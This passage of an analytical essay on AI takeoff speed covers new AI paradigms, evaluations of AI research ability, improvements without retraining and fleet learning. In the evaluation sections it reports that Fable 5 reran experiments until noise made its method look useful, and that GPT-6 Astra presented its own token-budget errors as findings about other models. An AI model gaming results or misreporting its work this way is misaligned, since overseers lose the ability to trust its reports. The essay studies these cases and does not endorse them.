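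Byrnes expects a working version of the new paradigm to need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training. Once the paradigm is clearly relevant to human-level AI, he estimates that reaching superintelligence would require 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. This would take two years at most, and possibly no time if a single training run passes both points.

His reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no easy way to go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like learner has to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Anything that would stop it from becoming superhuman would also stop it from becoming useful, so most of the obstacles are gone by the time it is useful. Developers could then make it faster and larger and run more copies, so takeoff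 would be abrupt even if AI did none of the research.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known defender of the gradual view. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. One argument for this view is that if a far more powerful method existed, someone would already have found it, or at least a weaker version worth money. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, though he gives a few examples, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also thinks a new paradigm would attract little money until it could do things that language models can't.

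Byrnes also predicts that language models will help the search for a new paradigm only as programming tools do. If language models can find one themselves, the discovery becomes part of the AI-driven research that takeoff models are meant to describe.

Christiano also argues that speed, size and copying could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so those advantages would already be used up by the time it got there. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that lets the new AI become impressive but holds it back from superintelligence, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is weak support for a limit of 30 person-years, since nobody knows how the algorithm works.

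Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that a new paradigm would continue the existing trend in AI progress. AI companies have little reason to gamble on one while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalls, they will try alternatives until one works, and progress will resume from where it stopped, at about the same rate. The post also estimates when a new paradigm will arrive, assuming that the remaining wait will probably be about as long as the wait so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the median estimate for something as important is nine more years, with a 25% chance within three.

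But according to the same post, most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and companies now have the computing power ready. This is a reason to expect a new paradigm to rise faster than the last one. If its advantage grows with scale, companies would get the large advantage from the start.

The historical evidence is mixed. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report cites the research group AI Impacts, which found that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, but it also notes that discontinuities "aren't that rare". Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, and adds that it can still be very fast. He found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, and his 6% probability was for a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

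The transformer would not have met that standard. A 77-fold saving equals just under two years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or about three years at 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate of training computation alone. Matching the efficiency of human learning in one step would equal about four years of progress at the tenfold rate, based on Davidson and Houlden's numbers.

Byrnes's proposal is larger, because he expects human-level AI to need a thousand times less training computation than the language models of 2022. Davidson put the largest training run at about 3 × 10^24 operations in early 2023, so Byrnes's figure is around 3 × 10^21. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the assumed 10^28, and about 300 times less than the estimate for a human lifetime, so the brain comparison alone can't justify it. A reduction of 6.5 orders of magnitude would replace 13 years of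 progress at half an order of magnitude a year, the average speed in Davidson's simplest calculation, and would count as a jump. It would replace only six and a half years at tenfold a year, which is too few to count as a jump, so Davidson's 6% can't simply be applied to a period of faster progress.

These conversions cover only the saving on the way to human level. If language models can never get much further, no number of years is equivalent to the new paradigm, and a forecaster has to add it by hand, with a probability, a date and a duration. Byrnes guessed that it would arrive 5 to 25 years from 2025, which is later than the AI Futures Project's current medians for the start of takeoff. On his timeline, the discovery would probably come too late to speed up the takeoff those forecasters expect, unless AI researchers find it first.

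## Whether AI systems could find a new paradigm quickly

To find a new paradigm, AI systems would have to come up with the idea, recognise that it is better than their other ideas, test it at small scale, and make it work in a frontier training run. One slow step would limit how much the whole search could speed up. If all four steps took equal time today and AI made three of them a hundred times faster, the search would still take just over a quarter as long as it does now.

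### Having the idea

The best evidence that AI can produce new ideas comes from mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October 2026 it released 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which the paper very roughly estimates to cost $100 to $1,000.

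djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months during the wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The Riemann hypothesis fell in November to Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models.

Brute search seems unlikely to explain most of OpenAI's 372 results. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, but only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI results on the top 300 problems. The share among human results over the past decade was a quarter.

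Many of the new proofs seem to combine known methods in ways nobody had tried. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which came before Alpöge's proof, mainly made two existing methods compatible. A new AI paradigm could arise the same way. The transformer kept attention, a mechanism from 2014, and dropped the word-by-word processing that researchers had combined it with.

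AI research differs from this kind of mathematics in two ways. First, mathematicians had already written the problems down, whereas nobody can state precisely the problem that a new paradigm would solve. Second, checking a proof takes little effort, whereas finding out that an idea in AI research is bad usually takes an experiment. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model that fails on nine problems out of ten is still very useful if a computer can discard the failures.

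The evidence from machine learning is much less impressive. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as the human researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approach. Making the population of AI researchers up to 17 times larger barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that millions of copies would make up for weak ideas.

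Matching human papers is a strange test of whether AI can find a new paradigm, because most of the field wouldn't be working on one. Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by asking experts to rate proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings. But several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result is weaker evidence about the strongest models.

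### Recognising a good idea

AI can write proposals far faster than anyone can test them, so a fast search depends on choosing the right ones to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Human researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 was a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human rate.

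Training can improve this kind of judgement. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that eleven frontier models barely beat chance at ranking research pitches in management, but models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did much better. A developer could try the same with machine learning papers, but the model would learn what reviewers tend to accept, which may be a poor guide to an idea that breaks with the field's usual approach.

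Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed had impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped those ideas after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

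Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The project's leaders also disclose that they are known for the view that self-improving AI is unlikely to lead to explosive progress.

Epoch found similar behavior when it tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Most benchmark tasks have checkable answers, so benchmarks can miss large differences in open-ended work.

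An earlier round of the same tests shows how a bad judgement can spoil a good experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Settling for first attempts would be especially harmful in a search for a new paradigm. The first version of a new method has to compete with an old one that thousands of people have spent years tuning, so a researcher who gives up after one disappointing result would reject nearly every new method.

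### Testing it at small scale

AI is much better at this step. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits.

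Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best experts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per run, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025.

Models have recently become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results doubled at a steady rate, every 14.6 months, from 2023 to 2026. The trend in final quality is the more relevant one here, because a new paradigm would be a much better final result.

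Jaffe and Sherburn also put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model. The probability that improving taste alone makes progress accelerate by itself rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on TasteVal. TasteVal gives the researcher the problem, but choosing the problem is a large part of finding a new paradigm.

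The researchers also used Fable 5.0 to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component structurally. Inventing a component may simply not be a good way to improve a clear score in forty hours on one chip.

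Most research has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

AI also speeds up human researchers at this step. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, which is also a task with a clear score. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

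In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used their InnovationEval to test whether AI can find a new learning method from scratch. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which the AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Sol apparently copied older methods and achieved at most 15% of the published gain, after accounting for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain, but reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made its method look useful.

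Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't fully match its result, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. This is only one task, though, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on it than models from a year ago would have.

Specialised search systems have had more success. In 2025, Liu and colleagues' *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* described an AI system that ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 new designs that beat earlier ones. All were variants of linear attention, a form of the transformer's central mechanism that needs less computation, and the largest models had about 340 million parameters. The same year, Oh and colleagues' *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* described a program that developed a learning rule from the experience of many game-playing agents. Although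 the rule was tested only in games and simulated environments, it beat every rule that people had designed for learning on Atari games.

### Making it work at frontier scale

A method that outperforms others in small models can lose its advantage in larger ones. Wen and colleagues' *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The best ones trained models of 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard method, but models of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Liu and colleagues tested their designs only up to 340 million parameters, so they could have missed a similar decline.

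The opposite mistake, rejecting an architecture that would do better at larger scale, is worse for a paradigm search. In the speech results in the previous section, transformers overtake LSTMs at about 3.5 × 10^18 operations. An LSTM would have matched a transformer trained with 10^18 operations while using 20% less computation. An AI that tested thousands of architectures at that scale would have rejected the transformer.

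How fast AI could find a new paradigm depends largely on how much computation it takes to see that the paradigm is better. Suppose a developer is planning a training run of 10^27 operations and uses 1% as much computation for tests. That is enough for 100,000 tests of 10^20 operations each, but only ten tests of 10^24. If the advantage shows up at 10^20, AI can make up for poor judgement by testing many ideas. If it only shows up at 10^24, success depends almost entirely on choosing the right ten ideas to test, which current models are bad at.

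Some of the most important breakthroughs took little computation. The 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom, took five or six days to train on two gaming chips. The larger transformer in the original 2017 paper took three and a half days on eight chips, or about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. One H100 at 40% of its peak rate could repeat that run in 16 hours, well within the TasteVal budget. These figures leave out failed experiments, but even a hundred times as much computation would be small for a company today.

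Byrnes thinks the missing piece is an insight, specifically an algorithm that would need only about 3 × 10^21 operations to train to human level. Each agent in InnovationEval had about 4 × 10^21 operations, assuming chips similar to the H100 running at 40% of peak. If Byrnes is right, agents already have enough computation to find a new paradigm and lack only the idea.

Reasoning is the best example for the other side, and it fits well with Forethought's suggestion that each scale makes its own algorithms available. When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, it did little or nothing for models with fewer than around 100 billion parameters, so nobody could have discovered its value with the computing budget of the original transformer.

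The breakthroughs that took little computation are also weaker evidence than they seem, because for decades researchers could run only small experiments and so could find only the ideas that small experiments reveal. Thousands of people have since looked for more ideas of this kind, and those that remain may take more computation to find. But this argument assumes that they searched well, and most of them have spent recent years improving transformers. An AI that could work on unfashionable ideas for the equivalent of centuries might find something they missed, though the agents in the tests above gave up much too early to do this.

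AI can help with the final step by writing training code, finding faults and predicting which experiments are worth running. On TasteVal, models have closed half the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's score and the best possible prediction. However, Jaffe and Sherburn don't expect models to close 90% of it until about 2030, and experiments in an unfamiliar paradigm would presumably be harder to predict than the ordinary ones in their data. Better predictions also don't shorten the final training run.

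### Telling a new paradigm from faster ordinary progress

Rising benchmark scores, more solved problems and higher efficiency on TasteVal could all come from AI making ordinary improvements more quickly, so faster progress alone would not be a sign of a new paradigm.

A developer could look for the difference by training the old and new methods at several sizes and checking whether the saving grows. Between 10^19 and 10^22 operations, the transformer's saving would grow about 3.5-fold using the speech figures and about 15-fold using the language figures. A steady rise of that size would be visible long before anyone paid for a frontier run. A better balance between model size and training text could also produce a rise, so the developer would have to give the old method its best balance at every size before comparing.

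This test doesn't work for an ability that the old method never reaches, because there is no saving to measure. The early sign would instead be a small, cheap model doing something that much larger models of the old kind can't. People outside the company would probably see only the finished model, and might first notice that it performed far better than expected for the amount of computation used to train it.

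## Software improvements that need no new training run

A better training algorithm helps only once a company has used it to train a new model, which takes months for the largest models. Davidson and Houlden's equations leave out this delay. In their model, AI labour grows in step with software, so AI researchers become more productive as soon as they find an improvement. Some improvements do work almost that quickly. A company can give its existing models a better search tool, or make them cheaper to run, within days. How much these improvements matter for takeoff depends mainly on how long other improvements must wait for a training run.

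### How much retraining slows the loop

In the earlier example, software doubled ten times in the 3.2 months after full research automation. A 100-day training run that began on the first day would end just after the tenth doubling. If no new model arrives and nothing the AI researchers discover makes them more productive, the ten doublings take 9.2 months, because ideas still get harder to find and each doubling takes 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as long as the one before. By Davidson and Houlden's figures, post-training enhancements supply a quarter to a third of the growth in training efficiency. If these enhancements take effect at once and all other improvements have to wait for a new model, the ten doublings take between six and seven months.

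Counting only the improvements that need no new training run understates progress, because new models would also arrive and their training could get shorter. A company can use part of any efficiency gain to finish training sooner instead of building a smarter model. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still deliver ten times the effective compute. If every run takes a fixed fraction k of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs stays below 1/(1 − k) times the length of the first. With a two-month first run, the limit is 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. Whether an explosion still happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort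 doubles. Retraining delays an explosion without preventing it as long as r stays above 1 after part of the gains has gone to shortening runs, though Eth and Davidson accept that it might not.

Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in two ways, first theoretically, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median parameters imply that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. This raises the total from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The most explosive scenarios slow down the most, because if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining makes it two. The medians in Davidson and Houlden's model imply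 a much gentler acceleration, in which software must double 20 times for the pace to double, so the extra doubling adds only 5%.

Davidson's spreadsheets gave a much longer delay. They start with an AI that can do all AI research and has just finished a 100-day training run of 10^29 operations. Software at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one spreadsheet, all the computation goes into research and every discovery takes effect immediately. In the other, half goes into research and half goes into continuing to train the model, using better algorithms as they arrive. Both calculate the number of months until software becomes infinite, a stand-in for whatever limit it would reach in reality.

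| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day initial run | Retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | not calculated | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson highlights the second row, where a 100-day run stretches 5 months to about 16, because the original run makes up most of the model's total training for a long time. After 60 days, the newest algorithms get four times as much out of each operation, but the model's accumulated effective compute is only 1.6 times what it was on the first day. Davidson's table puts it at 2.5 times on day 100 and 13 times on day 200, although his text gives 100 times for day 200.

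Despite the title, the second spreadsheet assumes that a company can apply every new algorithm to an existing model without starting again from scratch. A company that had to start again each time would lose the computation already used to train the model, so its delay would be longer.

The theory gives a delay of 20% and the spreadsheets give a factor of three because they make different assumptions about the first training run. The theory assumes that companies have been shortening their runs as progress sped up. The spreadsheets assume that the first run still takes 100 days, even though software is already improving ten times as fast as before. Starting with a 30-day run instead reduces the delay in the spreadsheets to about a factor of two.

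Shorter runs are more plausible if AI takes over research gradually, as it seems to be doing at Anthropic. A run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so fast progress makes long runs wasteful. *The longest training run* calculates that runs should last at most about three and a half years if only hardware improves, or about two and a half months if algorithms also improve and budgets grow. In the simplest version of this reasoning, a run keeps the algorithms it starts with, and its best length is 1/g, where g is the continuous growth rate. If software improves twofold every month, the best length is about six weeks.

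Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take 100 days. He cautioned that he had not modelled improvements in runtime efficiency or other post-training enhancements, which could allow a very fast takeoff with no retraining from scratch. His first spreadsheet shows what such a takeoff would look like. He thought it appropriate for modelling gains from better prompting, better use of tools, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning.

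### Ways to improve a model that already exists

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results for more than a dozen techniques for improving models that have already been trained. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 at mathematics and factual questions, although GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train. Most of the gains were above 5 and several were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training, but some techniques multiplied the computation needed to run the model by a hundred.

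If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gain of 5 equals about eight months of progress and a gain of 20 about sixteen. These conversions overstate the techniques' value, because most enhancements help with only a few tasks, while extra training helps with almost everything. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed a gain above 3,900 at that task but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could not tell how large the combined gains would be.

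Newer papers mostly report test scores, which are harder to turn into months. The simplest technique is to let the model think for longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the R1-Zero model got 71% of the problems in a US mathematics competition right with a single answer, and 87% when it gave 64 answers and submitted the most common one. Muennighoff and colleagues' *s1* (2025) made a model keep thinking whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score in the same competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of thirty. Voting works in this competition because every answer is a single number. A set of 64 research plans has no most common answer, so a company would need another way to pick the best one, and current models are poor at choosing between proposals.

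Scaffolding is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffolding for 80 rounds while the model stayed the same. The share of real software bugs it could fix rose from 20% to 50%. This is a small feedback loop of AI improving AI without a training run. But the agent began with very basic scaffolding and finished at about the level of the best hand-built open-source agents, so much of the gain was catching up. It is still unclear whether such a loop can go far beyond good human designs.

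Fine-tuning does involve training, though usually much less of it. R1-Zero had scored only 16% in the mathematics competition before DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers, which took it to 71%. All the extra training for the finished R1 model used about 5% as much chip time as the model underneath. This method works best where a computer can check the answer. It is also getting bigger. xAI said in 2025 that it had spent about as much computation on this stage for Grok 4 as on the original training, and a fine-tuning run of that size brings the wait back. (Fine-tuning could also pool what thousands of copies learn at work, which is a separate accelerant.)

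Cheaper inference leaves the model's abilities alone and lets the same chips run more copies. There are several ways to do it:

- Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely. Kurtic and colleagues (2025) ran over 500,000 tests on Llama 3.1 models and found practically no loss from using 8 bits per number instead of 16, which halves the memory. A developer can repeat the trick only a few times before running out of bits. Kumar and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) also found that it does more damage to models that have trained on a lot of text for their size.
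- Distillation trains a small model on a large one's answers. A student of R1 with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% in the mathematics competition, ahead of the 50% of an earlier reasoning model more than four times its size. The student mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so this makes existing ability cheaper without extending it.
- Caching keeps the results of text that the model has already read. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that over one day its cache supplied 56% of the text its models took in. A cache does nothing for the text that a model writes, and long reasoning is nearly all writing.

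(Faster low-level programs for the chips would help too, but their gains come from unused chip capacity.) Each of these improvements multiplies the number of AI researchers once, and in the earlier example doubling that number raised the pace by only 23%.

The last technique is to continue training an existing model. DeepSeek made V3.1 in August 2025 by training its V3 base model on about 840 billion more tokens (pieces of words), equal to 6% of V3's original training data. V3.1 scored 66% on a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 45% for the previous version. Some of that gain came from new fine-tuning, and DeepSeek did not separate its effect from that of the continued training. Continued training mostly keeps the old architecture, so a new paradigm would still require training from scratch. As the spreadsheet shows, a few weeks of better training also do not immediately outweigh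 the months of training already in the model.

### Trading training for thinking time

Using more computation when a model runs can also substitute for a larger training run. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy cites an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A company could therefore train a model that is slightly too weak for the job and make up the difference by using more computation when running it.

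Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives the example of a company that uses 10^26 operations to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. Doubling the operations used to run the model allows twice as many copies and doubles the output. Doubling the training operations instead produces a more efficient model, which also doubles the output for the same amount of compute spent running it. The company can substitute one for the other over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, beyond which returns diminish in both directions.

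The trade matters in the Full Takeoff Model because a company that can train AI for every cognitive task usually has far more computation than it needs to run that AI, as Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains. If training takes Davidson's figure of 10^36 operations and running each copy takes 10^16 operations a second, chips that could do the training in about four months could then run ten trillion copies. In one of his examples, a company stops training at 10^34 operations and gets the output of one billion of the stronger AIs by using enough computation to run 100 billion of them.

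He thought longer thinking could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including this effect brought full automation forward by about five years. That is consistent with his earlier figure of half an order of magnitude a year for progress without AI's help, since one to three orders of magnitude would take two to six years at that rate. At one order of magnitude a year, they would take one to three years. Takeoff itself does not get shorter if longer thinking reduces the training needed for 20% automation and for 100% automation by the same factor.

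The model limits how far extra runtime compute can substitute for a larger training run. Davidson ranked this limit seventh among the parameters that most affect takeoff speed. The version reviewed in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* had this tradeoff switched off. The reviewer objected that companies would obviously make the tradeoff and that the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson had written that experiments supported trading a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow almost unlimited trading. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis put the limit at about three orders of magnitude.

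The figure of ten trillion spare copies also depends on the very high training requirement. At Davidson and Houlden's later figure of 10^28 operations, chips that can do the training in four months could run 100,000 copies with the same compute per copy, or the equivalent of 1,000 if each used 100 times as much compute to think for longer. Better algorithms would reduce the compute each copy needs, so the real number could be much higher, but the surplus is far smaller if powerful AI turns out to need much less compute to train.

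Companies have probably already captured some of the gains from shifting compute from training to inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer who can substitute one for the other should divide compute roughly equally between them. A company that already does this when takeoff begins has less to gain from letting its models think longer than one that uses nearly all its compute for training.

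### How far a fixed model can go

Repeated attempts help only with problems that the model sometimes solves. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning with rewards for correct answers. The fine-tuned models did better with one attempt, but the originals solved more problems when given enough attempts, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues got a different result when they trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that the original never solved at any number of attempts they tested. So fine-tuning can probably add new abilities, but this takes more training and time.

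The benefit of extra thinking also depends on the starting model. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows that in a simple linear model, additional training makes errors fall faster with each further attempt, until that benefit levels off. A developer with a fixed budget should keep training until then. For language models, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who plan to sample many answers should train a smaller model on much more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, and that this still holds after fine-tuning. The best model for long thinking is therefore one trained for that purpose, which may require a new training run. Such a model may also be a poor candidate for quantisation, given what Kumar and colleagues found.

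All this suggests that gains from improving a fixed model diminish over time. For takeoff, though, they only have to last until the next model is ready. If training takes six weeks, six weeks of better scaffolding and fine-tuning may be enough to keep progress going, and the same techniques can then be applied to a better model.

Longer thinking also takes up chips that could run more researchers or more experiments. Davidson and Houlden's medians give a rough estimate of how much this slows software progress. If every AI researcher makes ten parallel attempts at each problem, the same chips support a tenth as many researchers, and progress slows by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. If each researcher thinks for ten times as long before acting, progress slows by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, because the delay affects every step. Longer thinking speeds up progress overall only if the better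 answers more than make up for this slowdown. They might in mathematics, but there is little evidence yet for open-ended research.

GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes longer thinking for users from longer thinking during development, where the developer trains the model on the results. Later copies can then give the good answers quickly, without repeating the extra computation each time. The improvement lasts, but it requires computation up front and another round of fine-tuning.

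The measured software trend already includes these gains at their past rate, so they matter here only if they come faster than before. They might, because AI researchers waiting for training runs would have a strong incentive to work on scaffolding, prompting and short fine-tuning, where experiments need little computation. Eth and Davidson estimate r at 0.5 to 2 with hardware held constant, and nearer the top of that range if such methods can yield large gains.

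How to correct a forecast for improvements that need no retraining depends on the model. Davidson and Houlden's equations already assume that no improvement needs retraining, so the larger correction to their model is probably to add a delay for those that do. The AI Futures Model has included training time since August, so a shift towards methods that need no new training run would make takeoff faster than it forecasts.

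## Skills learned by one copy and shared with all

Once a company has trained an AI that can do research, it can run thousands of copies, which takeoff models already count. But Davidson and Houlden's equations add up the copies as if they were separate human researchers, and copies of one model might help each other in ways that people can't. If one copy spends a week working out why large training runs keep crashing, the company could give that knowledge to all the others by the next morning. Copies might also exchange their internal states (the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads and thinks) instead of writing messages.

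### The case for learning as a fleet

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and share the results by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the argument to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines one run by a central AI that sends out specialised copies and takes back everything they learn. He is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. But in a 2025 post, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel went further. He suggested that once AI can learn on the job as people do, pooling the experience of all the copies at work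 in the economy might cause an intelligence explosion without any more progress in algorithms.

Kokotajlo's version doesn't require AI to learn as efficiently as people. He thinks learning from the whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for each agent's need for more data. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company fine-tunes its model on data from real work every week, and later every day.

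In a comment on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader argues that a fleet might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but would still learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an example of 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together they would go through about 2,500 years of experience every day. If AIs need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, copies that pool their experience would each gain the equivalent of two and a half years of human learning a day, compared with 43 minutes for a copy learning alone.

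The real gain would be smaller, because much of the experience would be repetitive. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next 1,000 less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. In AI research, much of the useful feedback comes from experiments, and adding copies doesn't add chips for running experiments. According to the same comment, a fleet can't learn to win wars this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

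### How copies could pool what they learn

Developers already use Hinton's method to train large models. Each copy processes different data and computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change to reduce the copy's errors. The system averages the lists and applies the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical. This works well for predicting text, because the next word immediately shows how wrong the prediction was. It is harder with experience from work, because an agent that has just finished a week-long project has nothing to compute a gradient from until someone or something scores the result.

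Each copy could instead fine-tune on its own work for a while, after which the company would average the copies' weights. To save memory, the company can train and average only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. The copies have to start from the same model for the averages to be meaningful.

Merging the weights of separately trained copies loses a lot of what they learned. In *TIES-Merging* (2023), Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight different tasks. Each copy averaged 90.5% on its own task. A plain average of their weights scored 65.8% across the eight tasks, and a more careful merge, which removed small changes and resolved conflicts between the rest, scored 73.6%. A single model trained on all the data together scored 88.9%. A larger model lost about 8 points in the careful merge instead of 17, so the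 loss may shrink as models get larger. However, the experiment is old, and sorting images is much simpler than doing a job.

Pooling the data worked better than pooling the weights, which supports training one model on the transcripts of all the copies' work. Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with suggesting that agents could bring their experience back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from it in batches. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) explains why this is difficult. The transcripts come from an older version of the model, so the new version learns from choices it might not make itself. Trying several alternatives requires copies of the working environment that all start from the same state, and these are expensive to build. A long task is often scored with a single number, which leaves out most of what happened.

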